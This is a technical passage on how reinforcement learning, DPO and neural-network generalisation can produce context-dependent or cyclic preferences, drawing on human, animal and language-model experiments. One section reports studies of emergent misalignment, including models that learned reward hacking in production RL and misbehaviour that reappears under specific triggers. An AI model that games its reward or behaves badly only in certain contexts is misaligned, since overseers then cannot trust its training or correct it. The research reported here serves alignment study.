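where *r̄* is the average reward the agent currently earns on that menu. If all the logits start out equal, *r̄* is 9.5 on the first menu and 3 on the second. A's update is ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 and C's is ½ × 2 = 1. After one step of size 1 on each menu, an agent that carries these logits over to a new pair picks C over A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.75)), or about 68 per cent, although A pays twice as much.

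More training on the same two menus does not correct this. The reward gap between C and D is four times the gap between A and B, so with small steps, the logit gap between C and D ends up larger than the one between A and B by log 4. Half of this difference comes from a higher logit for C and half from a lower logit for D. C's logit therefore ends up ½ log 4 above A's, and the odds of choosing C over A approach e^(½ log 4) = 2, a probability of two-thirds.

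Adding a constant to both rewards does affect the noise in training. With rewards of 10 and 9, an update raises A's logit by 5 when the agent picks A and lowers it by 4.5 when the agent picks B, for an average change of 0.25. With rewards of 1,010 and 1,009, the changes are +505 and −504.5, with the same average. Programmers usually subtract a baseline, such as an estimate of *r̄*, to reduce this noise, and the derivation above shows why this is safe. Without a baseline, a short run could leave A with a very high or very low logit by chance.

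### Group-normalised rewards and direct preference optimisation

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method for language models, the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt. Each response's reward is then replaced by an advantage,

(*r*ᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Adding a constant to every reward for the prompt raises the mean by the same amount and doesn't change the standard deviation. Here the constant cancels exactly in every group, so it doesn't add noise either.

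Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of the reward gap's size. In a large group split evenly between A and B, the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for C and D. One step raises the logits of A and C by 0.5 each. The agent is then equally likely to choose A or C, and further training on the two menus keeps those probabilities equal.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses that raters have compared, without fitting a separate reward model first. It starts from the policy that would maximise reward if the model also paid a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from a reference model:

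π(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) e^(*r*(*x*,*y*)/β) / Z(*x*).

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response, and Z(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

*r*(*x*,*y*) = β log[π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)] + β log Z(*x*).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater picks one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the term with Z(*x*) cancels. Two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt therefore predict the same labels and lead to the same policy. The comparisons contain no information about that constant, so more raters or better optimisation can't recover it.

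If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with the rewards above, they pick A over B 73 per cent of the time and C over D 98 per cent of the time. With β = 1 and equal starting logits, DPO matches these figures by moving the logits of A and B to 0.5 and −0.5, and those of C and D to 2 and −2. The table compares these results with those of a learner that stores each option's average reward, as many value-based methods do.

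| Learner | Value stored for A | Value stored for C | Picks C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, one step | 0.25 | 1 | 68% |
| GRPO, one step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| DPO, fully trained | 0.5 | 2 | 82% |
| Average reward, with a softmax | 10 | 5 | 0.7% |

The missing constant is harmless for most language-model training, because users don't ask an assistant whether its best recipe is better than its best proof. It matters when the model has to choose between things it learned about under different prompts, for example when deciding which of two tasks to do first.

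### From a wrong order to a cycle

The policy-gradient agent ranks the options C, A, B, D, although their order by reward is A, B, C, D. The agent's ranking is still transitive because each option has a single logit that stays the same on every menu. The agent therefore fits a score model and satisfies even strong stochastic transitivity. This shows that training in separate contexts is not enough to produce a cycle.

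Preferences can form a cycle only if the value of at least one option changes with the menu. If C's logit were 1 beside A but −0.5 beside B, the agent would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A network that reads the whole menu before choosing, as a language model does, can represent this. The constant-shift result shows that rewards from separate contexts will not force these values to agree, but it doesn't show whether such a network will learn one value for C or several.

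### People who learn which option is better in its pair

Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people. In a typical experiment, participants learn by trial and error to choose within fixed pairs of options. In a transfer test, they then choose between options from different pairs, usually without being told what they won. Participants who have learned how much reward each option gives should do well on the new pairs, while those who have learned only which option is better in its original pair will make predictable mistakes.

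One such task has four pairs of slot machines, with average payoffs of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. The $18 machine is the better one in its pair, and the $21 machine is the worse one in its pair. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri report in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) that Hayes and Wedell found that people choosing between machines like these two frequently took the one that was better in its own pair, although it paid less.

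Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017), in *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, ran three experiments, with 30, 24 and 21 participants, using pairs of abstract symbols that paid off with different probabilities. Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, mixed gains and losses in two experiments with 20 and 40 participants. Their four pairs of options allowed 28 comparisons in the transfer phase, where participants seemed to prefer some losses. This would be strange if participants had learned the absolute amounts. It makes more sense if losing ten cents a quarter of the time felt like a success because the other option in the pair lost ten cents three-quarters of the time.

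*Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning* describes a cleaner test, in which participants chose between two options of equal absolute value. During learning, each option had been paired with a different partner, and the gap in value was larger for one pair than for the other. About 65 per cent of first choices in the transfer phase went to the same option, whether participants had seen both outcomes during learning or only the outcome of their own choice. Someone who had learned only absolute values should have chosen each option half the time. However, the effect was modest, and it was no longer statistically significant over all four repetitions of the choice (p = 0.083 and 0.063 for the two feedback conditions).

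Researchers disagree about why people do this. One explanation is that people rescale each outcome to the range of outcomes in its context. Another is that they add an internal reward to the money. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) found slightly more support for the internal reward. Its model comparison gave that explanation a weight of 0.50 across participants, against 0.39 for rescaling and 0.01 for a learner with unbiased values. In both of the leading explanations, an option's value depends on the context in which the person encountered it.

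*Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* proposes a simpler explanation, that people tend to repeat what they have done often. During learning, they mostly pick the better option in each pair, so habit alone would favour that option later. The study reanalyses six earlier datasets, including two from Klein and colleagues and two from Bavard and colleagues. In the other two, with 100 participants each, the experimenters had blocked the best option in some contexts during learning, so that participants had to repeat the second-best. The difference between the two explanations matters less for agents trained by policy gradient, because a policy network learns how readily to take each action, which makes a relative value and a habit much the same thing.

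### Language models with slot machines

The same transfer test works on language models. In their earlier study, Hayes and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B the slot-machine task in words, with a complete record of past payoffs in every prompt, and both showed the bias. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) then tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-2-70B and Mixtral 8x7B on five tasks. Each model did each task 30 times with a neutral list of outcomes and 30 times with an added sentence comparing the outcomes in each round, for 1,200 runs in all.

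The added comparisons raised the share of correct choices from 74.6 to 81.5 per cent on the original pairs but lowered it from 77.1 to 73.4 per cent on the transfer test. The transfer score fell because the models favoured options that had been better in their original pairs, even when those options paid less. This is clearest in the task with payoffs from $15 to $36, which has 16 transfer choices between an option that was better in its pair and one that was worse. The former pays more in ten of them, so a perfect agent would choose it 62.5 per cent of the time. The models chose it 72.1 per cent of the time with the neutral list and 92.6 per cent with the comparisons. Even if the models given the comparisons got all ten of those choices right, they must have picked the lower-paying option in about 80 per cent of the other six.

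With the neutral list, the models chose the relatively better option significantly more often than a perfect agent would in two of the five tasks, and with the comparisons they did so in four. In the remaining task, the relatively better option in each pair or triplet of machines was almost always the better one overall, so the models could hardly choose it more often than a perfect agent would.

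To explain the choices, Hayes and colleagues fitted a learning rule in which the value of an outcome is

*v* = (1 − ω)*x*_abs + ω*x*_rel.

Here *x*_abs is the payoff's position within the range of all payoffs so far, *x*_rel is its position within the current round, and ω is the weight on relative value. The average ω was 0.13 with the neutral list and 0.26 with the comparisons. Weights this small can reverse a choice. In the slot-machine task, payoffs run from about $12 to $39, so the $21 machine is ahead of the $18 machine by 3/27, or 0.11, on the absolute scale, but behind it by 1 on the relative scale. Any ω above 0.1 makes the $18 machine look better than the $21 machine, and any ω above 0.25 makes it look better than the $27 machine too.

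A learner of this type ends training with one value for each machine, so the rule predicts a wrong order in the transfer test rather than a cycle. The rule also needed a term for a separate bias towards whichever machine the prompt listed first.

The models in these experiments learned from the record in the prompt, without gradient updates, so their mistakes can't have come from a constant dropping out of an update during the task. Earlier fine-tuning doesn't fully explain the mistakes either. Hayes and colleagues also tested Gemma-7B, a model with no fine-tuning, on the same slot machines. It chose the relatively better option 61 per cent of the time with the neutral list, about as often as a perfect agent would, but 91 per cent of the time with the comparisons. With the neutral list, the difference in relative value significantly predicted the activity of 3 per cent of the units in the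 model's final hidden layer, and the difference in absolute value predicted 19 per cent. With the comparisons, relative value predicted 72 per cent and absolute value 2 per cent.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and they had to answer without giving an explanation. In the earlier study, asking a model to estimate the expected payoffs before choosing almost eliminated the bias. So the models had the information they needed to rank all the machines, and the prompt affected how much of it they used.

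### Conduct that changes with the setting

Slot machines have known payoffs, so every new pair has a right answer. In more ordinary training, the contexts are kinds of conversation and the options are ways of behaving. Much of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may give dangerous medical advice.

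*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examined three proposed remedies. All three reduced or eliminated bad behaviour on the standard test questions, but some of it returned when the question resembled the training data. In one experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes, of which 20 per cent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The model then gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, it gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time.

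Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations produced higher rates. Even when 90 per cent of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25 per cent, and for GPT-4.1 it was 43 per cent. The second remedy, training on insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, worked much better. The Python format still produced misaligned answers about ten times as often as the standard questions, but the rate was only 0.41 per cent.

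The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, in the hope that the model won't behave that way without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on a dataset that teaches GPT-4.1 to take on the persona of Hitler when a question asks for a particular format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31 per cent of its answers. In nine of the ten models trained with inoculation, the persona largely disappeared when there was no system prompt. It appeared almost every time when the training instruction was restored. In some models it also appeared when they were instructed to avoid unexpected characters, which suggests they were reacting more to the wording than to its meaning.

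In most of these results, context changes how often the model chooses an option without reversing its preference. A model that gives a harmful answer 8.7 per cent of the time still prefers the harmless one under the majority rule. The persona result does exceed 50 per cent, as does one from the original work on emergent misalignment, where the share of misaligned answers from GPT-4o trained only on insecure code rose from 20 to 65 per cent when the prompt evoked coding.

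Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can reduce its training loss either by changing its overall tendencies or by learning a tendency tied to features of the context. The overall change raises the loss on harmless examples from other contexts, but the contextual one does not. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* indicates that the harmless examples may not be necessary. In that study, three models were trained only on harmful examples, each with a trigger, and the triggers alone were enough to contain the misalignment, which had baseline rates of 9.5 to 23.5 per cent.

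These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses, rather than reinforcement learning. The closest evidence from reinforcement learning is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose models had learned to get reward by exploiting flaws in how their tasks were scored. According to Dubiński and colleagues' account, safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. Safety training of this kind compares one chat response with another, so any effect on the model's behaviour as an agent depends on generalisation.

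Context dependence after reinforcement learning is not always serious. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to exploit flawed coding tasks through reinforcement learning alone. Their strategies depended on context and generalised to a limited extent to tasks other than coding, but the models showed basically no misalignment beyond the exploits themselves.

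Dubiński and colleagues also added two features of typical reinforcement learning to fine-tuning with inoculation. When they trained GPT-4.1 on its own responses instead of another model's, misaligned answers under the training instruction fell from 21.6 to 11.6 per cent. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind each response reduced such answers from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent, although some of that drop occurred even when the reasoning was cut out. Full reinforcement learning may therefore produce less context dependence than these experiments did, but the researchers didn't test it directly.

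### Context dependence that earns more reward

In the cases so far, training failed to remove context dependence, but sometimes the reward itself favours it. *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) uses a mathematical model of an animal trying to survive the winter to show that the best strategy can violate transitivity. The available options, including those the animal doesn't choose now, affect what it can expect in future. An option it doesn't choose now can serve as insurance against a run of bad luck.

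In a small example, a forager needs three units of food over two days to survive, and the same foods are available on both days. Berries provide one unit with probability 0.9 and two units otherwise. Fishing provides two units with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. Hunting deer provides three units with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The reward is 1 for surviving and 0 for starving. If the forager makes the best choice on the second day, its chances of survival are as follows:

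| Foods available on both days | Best first choice | Other first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Berries and fish | Berries, 82% | Fish, 80% |
| Fish and deer | Fish, 72% | Deer, 64% |
| Berries and deer | Deer, 64% | Berries, 46% |

On the first day, the best policy prefers berries to fish, fish to deer, and deer to berries. Berries are a good start if the forager can fish the next day, since it will probably need two more units. They are a poor start if the only alternative is deer, because two attempts at a deer give better odds than one. Gradient descent on this episodic objective would favour these cyclic preferences, because any consistent ranking lowers the chance of survival on at least one menu.

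The same example shows the insurance effect. If all three foods are available on both days, the best first choice is fish, with an 88 per cent chance of survival, against 82 for berries and 64 for deer. Adding deer to the options reverses the preference between berries and fish, even though the forager doesn't hunt deer on the first day. It goes fishing because, if it catches nothing, it can still survive by catching a deer on the second day.

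Uncertainty about the future can have the same effect. The University of Bristol's article *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* describes a later model by McNamara, Trimmer and Houston in which foods take different times to handle. An animal that gains food at the highest possible rate can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, because the foods it sees now are a clue to what will be available soon, and while busy with one food it can miss a better one. The article compares this to a small property developer who renovates one house at a time, so the length of each job affects which house to buy.

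*The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* argues that these violations of transitivity are only apparent, because the menu carries information and it is reasonable to choose differently with different information. For the forager, "berries today with fish tomorrow" and "berries today with deer tomorrow" are different prospects, and its choices among such prospects are consistent, but anyone who records only the food chosen on the first day will see a cycle.

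The chooser's condition can similarly mislead an experimenter. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* points out that an option's value depends on the chooser's state as well as on the option. A forager that already has two units of food should pick berries on the second day, while one that has none should hunt deer. An experiment that mixed hungry and well-fed animals could find preference reversals between menus that were caused by differences in hunger rather than by the menus.

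An experimenter can test whether reward favours an agent's context dependence by breaking the link between the menu and the future. Suppose the forager now gets all three foods on the second day whatever was on the first day's menu. The best policy then ranks fish first, berries second and deer third, with no cycle. An agent that uses the menu only to predict the next day's options will switch to this ranking once it learns that the menu no longer predicts them. An agent that has learned a fixed response to each menu will keep its cycle. Picking berries over fish will then lower its chance of survival by 6 percentage points, and picking deer over berries will lower it by 18. Similarly, Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, attribute some of animals' bad decisions to rules that work well where they evolved but badly in a new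 environment such as a laboratory.

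## How networks extend trained choices to new pairs

When an agent has learned to choose A over B and B over C, its untrained choice between A and C depends on how its network generalises. Psychologists study this kind of generalisation with a task called transitive inference. The experimenter puts items in a hidden order, say A to G, and trains the subject only on neighbouring pairs, such as A over B and B over C. The experimenter then tests the subject on pairs it has never seen together.

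With seven items, there are six training pairs and 15 new ones. Nine of the new pairs include A, which always won in training, or G, which always lost, so a subject can get these right without working out the order. The other six are harder. For example, B and D each won half of their training comparisons, and B ranks ahead only because it beat C, which beat D.

Kay, Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task*, note that primates, birds, rodents and insects can all do transitive inference. They tested whether neural networks can too, representing each item as a random list of 100 numbers so that the input didn't reveal the order. All 100 logistic regressions and all 100 feedforward networks chose correctly on every new pair.

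Recurrent networks, which received the two items one after the other and had to retain the first, all got the training pairs right but generalised less reliably to new pairs. When training started from weak connections and strongly penalised large weights and high activity, all 400 networks generalised perfectly. With strong initial connections and no penalties, 162 of 200 did so if all their connections could change, but only 65 of 200 did if the input connections were fixed.

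Success on the training pairs does not guarantee transitive preferences, because a mistake on a new pair creates a cycle. For example, a network that has learned B over C and C over D, and then picks D over B, has cyclic preferences. A mistake on a more distant pair also creates a cycle, since a chain of trained choices connects the two items. If the 135 failed networks in the worst group gave an answer to every pair, each had either a cycle or a preference that depended on which item came first.

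### One value for each item

Some networks have to be transitive because of how they represent a pair. Suppose one group of units responds only to the first item, another responds only to the second, and the output is a weighted sum of all of them. Then the output for items *j* and *k* is

f(*j*,*k*) = *u*ⱼ + *v*ₖ,

where *u*ⱼ is the contribution of *j* in first place and *v*ₖ that of *k* in second place. A positive output means choosing the first item, and a negative output means choosing the second. If training presents every pair in both orders with opposite labels, symmetry makes *v* the negative of *u*, and so

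f(*j*,*k*) = *r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ.

Each item now has a single rank value, *r*, and the network picks the item with the higher *r*. The network's preferences are transitive for the same reason as a score model's.

If a network is trained to output 1 for A against B and 1 for B against C, its values for the three items must satisfy *r*_A − *r*_B = 1 and *r*_B − *r*_C = 1. Many solutions fit, because adding the same number to all three values does not change the output. Gradient descent from zero weights finds the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is 1, 0 and −1. The output for A against C is then 2, twice the output for either trained pair, although training never included A against C.

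People and animals show a similar pattern, the symbolic distance effect, in which they choose more accurately between items further apart in the order. *Transitive reasoning as linear classification* (2026) obtains both the transitive choices and the distance effect from ordinary least squares, without assuming that the items have an order.

With a third training pair, C over A, no set of ranks can satisfy all three labels. The least-squares fit makes the ranks equal, just as the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores were equal for the three raters' cycle. The network's output is then off by 1 on every pair, and the network has no preference between any two items.

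To learn the cycle, the network needs units that respond to a particular pair of items. Write *t*ⱼₖ for what those units contribute:

f(*j*,*k*) = *r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ + *t*ⱼₖ.

With equal ranks and *t* = 1 for each of the three trained choices, this fits the cycle exactly. Psychologists call the cyclic version of the task transverse patterning, and people, animals and neural networks can all learn it. But a network with only pair-specific units would amount to a lookup table. It could memorise any set of choices but would have no basis for choosing between the options in a new pair.

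### The kernel model

Most networks fall between these extremes. *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference* (Lippl, Kay and colleagues, 2024) showed that one number, the conjunctivity factor α, determines how networks with fixed features behave on transitive inference. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) extended the theory to training data that contains an exception to the order.

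Their model has a large layer of units with random, fixed input weights, which turns each pair of items *x* into a list of features φ(*x*). Training changes only the output weights *w*, minimising the squared error on the labels (+1 or −1) plus a penalty of (1/*c*)‖*w*‖² on large weights. This is called kernel ridge regression because the result depends on the features only through the kernel, which measures how similar two pairs are by taking the dot product of their feature lists.

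The items have nothing in common with one another, so the kernel takes just three values. It is κ_s for a pair compared with itself, κ_o for two pairs that share an item in the same position, and κ_d for two pairs that share no item in the same position. The conjunctivity factor is

α = 1 − 2(κ_o − κ_d)/(κ_s − κ_d).

For example, suppose κ_s = 1 and κ_d = 0. If the network represents the two items separately, two pairs that share one item are half as similar as two identical pairs, so κ_o = 0.5 and α = 0. If sharing one item adds no similarity, κ_o = 0 and α = 1, which gives the lookup table. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise) has an α of about 0.15. Networks with one hidden layer typically have an α between 0 and 0.3.

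The trained output is a sum over the training pairs, each weighted by its similarity to the pair in question. A new pair (*j*,*k*) is never identical to a training pair, so the only similarities involved are κ_o and κ_d. Training pairs with *j* in first place add something that depends only on *j*, and those with *k* in second place add something that depends only on *k*. The output is therefore *u*ⱼ + *v*ₖ again, and because the labels for the two orders are opposite, it reduces to *r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ. A trained pair is also similar to itself, which adds a memorised response. The theorem of Cheng and Lippl puts the two cases together:

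- for a new pair, f(*j*,*k*) = *r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ
- for a trained pair with label *y*, f(*j*,*k*) = *my* + (1 − *m*)(*r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ)

Here *m* = α/(α + 1/*c̃*), where *c̃* is *c* multiplied by κ_s − κ_d. A larger 1/*c̃* means a stronger penalty. With no penalty and any α above zero, *m* is 1 and the network reproduces every training label exactly.

With three items, α = 0.15 and no penalty, the ranks are 0.74, 0 and −0.74 instead of 1, 0 and −1. For A against B, the ranks contribute 0.74 to the output and memory contributes the other 0.26. Memory contributes nothing for A against C, so the output is the difference in ranks, 1.48. If the training data contains the full cycle, the ranks are all zero and the whole output comes from memory.

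The theorem means that new pairs alone can never form a cycle in this model, whatever the labels were. In the earlier example of two separate menus, this model would also rank the untrained choices in a single order, though not necessarily by reward.

### One exception among nine items

Cheng and Lippl's main task uses nine items in order, with item 1 at the top. The network learns all eight neighbouring pairs and one exception, that item 6 beats item 4. Items 4, 5 and 6 therefore form a cycle, with three consistently ranked items above it and three below. Ideally the network would memorise the cycle and still rank the top three items above the bottom three.

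They chose this standard because they expect most exceptions to be local, and they checked it on poker. Three starting hands in Texas Hold'em can form a cycle, in which the first is more likely than not to beat the second, the second to beat the third, and the third to beat the first. When they drew sets of hands that matched the training pattern, the hands above such a cycle usually beat those below it.

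Their formula gives the following ranks when there is no penalty.

| Item | No exception, α = 0.15 | Exception, α = 0 | Exception, α = 0.15 | Exception, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 3 | 1.15 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 7 | −0.35 | −1 | −0.15 | 0.02 |
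| 8 | −0.67 | −2 | −0.55 | −0.09 |
| 9 | −1.24 | −3 | −1.15 | −0.36 |

When the network represents the items separately (α = 0), the three items in the cycle share one rank and the rest are in the right order. With α = 0.15, the ranks rise from item 4 to item 6, the reverse of the order in the neighbouring pairs. This lowers item 3 and raises item 7, but item 3 still ranks higher by 0.30. With α = 0.5, item 7 ranks above item 3, so the network prefers an item from the bottom list to one from the top list.

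The ranks rise across the cycle because large weights are costly. Cheng and Lippl show that the total cost of the weights is proportional to

(2/(1 − α)) × (sum of squared ranks) + (1/α) × (sum of squared memorised responses).

A flat solution and a centred solution can both fit all nine training labels. The flat solution gives the items in the cycle the same rank, as in the α = 0 column. Its squared ranks add up to 28, and memory has to supply a correction of 1 for each of the three pairs in the cycle, so the squared corrections add up to 3. The centred solution treats items 1 to 4 and items 6 to 9 as two separate lists, each with the ranks 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and puts item 5 at zero. Its squared ranks add up to only 10. But item 4 is at −1.5 and item 6 at 1.5, so memory has to make large corrections within the cycle, and their squares add up to 16.5.

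At α = 0.15, the flat solution has a penalty of about 86 and the centred one about 134. At α = 0.5, memory carries a smaller penalty, and the totals are 118 for the flat solution and 73 for the centred one. The best solution lies between the two, closer to flat when α is small and closer to centred when it is large. The centred solution gives item 3 a rank of −0.5 and item 7 a rank of 0.5, which is the mistake in the last column of the table.

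The formula puts item 7 above item 3 whenever

3α + 2/*c̃* > 1.

Without a penalty, a network makes the mistake only if α exceeds 1/3, and one-hidden-layer networks usually have a lower α than that. But a ReLU network also makes the mistake if the penalty 1/*c̃* is above 0.275. This is awkward because engineers use such penalties to improve generalisation and, in fine-tuning, to stop a model from forgetting what it learned before. In Kay and colleagues' experiments, whose training data contained no exceptions, stronger penalties went with better generalisation.

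Longer lists make the mistake more likely. If each list has four items instead of three, the threshold without a penalty falls from 0.33 to 0.17, barely above the value for a ReLU network. Adding two items to the cycle instead lowers it only to 0.31.

### Cycles that mix trained and new pairs

New pairs alone cannot form a cycle, but they can form one with trained pairs. At α = 0.15 without a penalty, the items in order of rank are 1, 2, 6, 3, 5, 7, 4, 8, 9. The network follows this order on every pair except two, where memory overrides the ranking and the network picks item 4 over item 5 and item 5 over item 6. Every cycle must include at least one of these two choices, because every other choice favors the higher-ranked item and rank can't fall at every step of a loop.

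Three of the 84 possible triples are cyclic, far fewer than the 21 expected if each choice were a coin toss. One is the trained cycle of 4, 5 and 6. Another combines the trained choice of 5 over 6 with the new choices of 6 over 3 and 3 over 5. The third combines the trained choice of 4 over 5 with the new choices of 5 over 7 and 7 over 4. So the one cycle in the training data has produced two new ones.

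The extra cycles are also fragile. Item 6 beats item 3 by only 0.04, compared with an output of 1 on the trained pairs, so a little noise in the network could reverse the choice. Without a penalty, the extra cycles disappear if α is below about 0.13. Cheng and Lippl also wouldn't count any of the choices involved as a mistake, since they don't specify how items inside the cycle should compare with items outside it.

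The mistake on items 3 and 7 is more serious. If a network has memorised 3 over 4, 4 over 5, 5 over 6 and 6 over 7, then picking 7 over 3 completes a cycle of five choices, four from training and one from generalisation.

A strong enough penalty removes all of these cycles. At α = 0.15 and a penalty of about 1, the memorised responses become too weak to override the ranks, and the network starts to get two of the ordinary neighbouring pairs wrong, picking 5 over 4 and 6 over 5. It still gets the exception right. Its choices now fit a single ranking, but only because of those two errors.

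If the training labels are transitive and link all the items in a chain, the ranks agree with every memorised response (for any α below 1), and all of the network's choices follow the same order. In this model, a cycle can therefore arise only if the training signal is inconsistent. Labels based on raters' majority votes can be inconsistent in this way, if majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but rewards that give each option a fixed number cannot.

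### Language models fine-tuned on an order

Cheng and Lippl tested these predictions by fine-tuning four language models: Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5 with 2 and 4 billion. The models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether one sports team would beat another. The teams were either real baseball teams or invented ones such as the Marysville Mudskippers, placed in a random order. In other versions, the models compared poker hands, with labels that were either correct or exactly reversed. They repeated each version with 50 or 100 different random orders.

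They trained the models in three ways. Full fine-tuning, which they used only on the smaller model of each family, changes all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains small additions to the weights, and linear probing trains only the final layer that produces the answer.

When the training pairs contained no exception to the order, the models usually scored above chance on new pairs, and no setting produced accuracy systematically below chance. In the versions with teams, full fine-tuning and linear probing also produced the symbolic distance effect. LoRA generally did worse, especially on the smaller Llama model. Most models also generalised better from correct poker labels than from reversed ones, so prior knowledge of poker affected how they extended the order.

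With the exception added, accuracy stayed above chance on new pairs within the top or bottom list. It was much less consistent on pairs that combined the two lists and on the three trained pairs of the cycle. Some models did well on these, while others were right less than half the time, which suggests a systematic mistake rather than guessing.

The pattern of mistakes fits the formula quite closely. In the linear probes, a stronger penalty lowered accuracy faster on 4 against 5 and on 5 against 6 than on the exception, where accuracy never fell below chance. On invented teams, Qwen3.5-4B eventually put item 7 above item 3 more often than not, while its accuracy on items 1 and 3 fell towards chance but not below it. With full fine-tuning, longer lists lowered performance more than a longer cycle did. The formula did not explain the effect of changing LoRA's rank, which sets the size of its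 additions.

These accuracies are averages over many random orders, so they don't show how often a single model's answers formed a cycle. A model that wrongly puts item 7 above item 3 may also have forgotten some of the neighbouring pairs that would complete the cycle. Counting cycles would require examining all 36 pairs in each fine-tuned model.

### Orders in the weights and orders in the prompt

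A transformer, the type of network behind language models, can learn an order from training, which stores it in the weights, or from a prompt that states it. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in small two-layer transformers. The items were images of handwritten characters, seven at a time.

To test learning in the weights, the experiment kept the order of the seven images the same throughout training and asked the network only about neighbouring pairs. The network then performed above chance on new pairs at every distance, and better on more distant ones. The strongest pattern in its final layer arranged the pairs by how far apart the two images were and which ranked higher, much as subtracting one rank from the other would.

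When the network was trained to learn in context, every training sequence had new images in a new order. Each sequence listed all the neighbouring pairs with their labels, then repeated one pair for the network to label. The network learned to do this almost perfectly, but it showed no transitive inference on new pairs. It did better than chance only on pairs that included the top or bottom item, which can be labelled correctly just because the top item always ranks higher and the bottom item always ranks lower.

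This happened because the network had learned to look up the answer. Some attention heads (the parts that move information between positions in the sequence) linked each label to the pair before it. Others found the earlier copy of the queried pair and copied its label. This method works perfectly for pairs in the list but gives no answer for any other pair. In terms of the kernel model, it is close to pure memory, although Geerts and colleagues did not measure α.

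Two changes to the training produced transitive inference in context. The first added distant pairs to the training questions, which trained the network directly on the kind of pair used in the test. The second pre-trained the network on linear regression problems, in which it had to infer a linear rule from examples in the sequence. These problems involved no order, yet the network afterwards made transitive choices and showed the distance effect.

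Geerts and colleagues also tested large language models with orders that either agreed or conflicted with knowledge stored in the models' weights. The models' reasoning was more transitive when the order agreed with that knowledge. Prompts to imagine the items on a line also led to more transitive answers than prompts to imagine them on a circle, particularly when the order conflicted with the stored knowledge.

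An agent's preferences may therefore be more consistent when they come from training rather than from a list of comparisons in its instructions. The difference is probably smaller for a large language model than for the two-layer network, because ordinary text contains many statements about items that are far apart in an order.

### From labels to rewards

All of these networks except the large language models in Geerts and colleagues' tests learned from labels that stated the right answer, whereas an agent trained on an episodic objective learns from rewards. In the kernel model, this matters less than one might expect. Suppose each episode is a single choice, the agent picks the first option with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and the two options earn *R*₁ and *R*₂. The expected policy-gradient update to the output weights is then proportional to

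(*R*₁ − *R*₂) *p*(1 − *p*) φ(*x*).

This is a multiple of the features φ(*x*) of the pair on offer, as it would be with labels. If the weights start at zero, the trained output is again a sum over training pairs weighted by similarity, and its value for a new pair is again *u*ⱼ + *v*ₖ. The agent may by chance end up biased towards the first or second position, but once its outputs for the two orders are combined, its preferences on new pairs follow a single ranking. The ranks will differ from those in the table because they depend on reward size and training length.

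The argument covers only episodes with fixed features and a single choice between two options. An agent that plans over many steps has to value situations as well as items, and nothing above shows that those values will be consistent with each other.

*An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* provides some experimental evidence. It describes networks whose connections keep changing during an episode, so that they can learn a new order from rewards in 30 trials. The networks showed the symbolic distance effect on sets of eight new items. But an outer round of training had already selected them for doing well on all pairs, including distant ones, so their transitivity was not a by-product of learning about neighbouring items.

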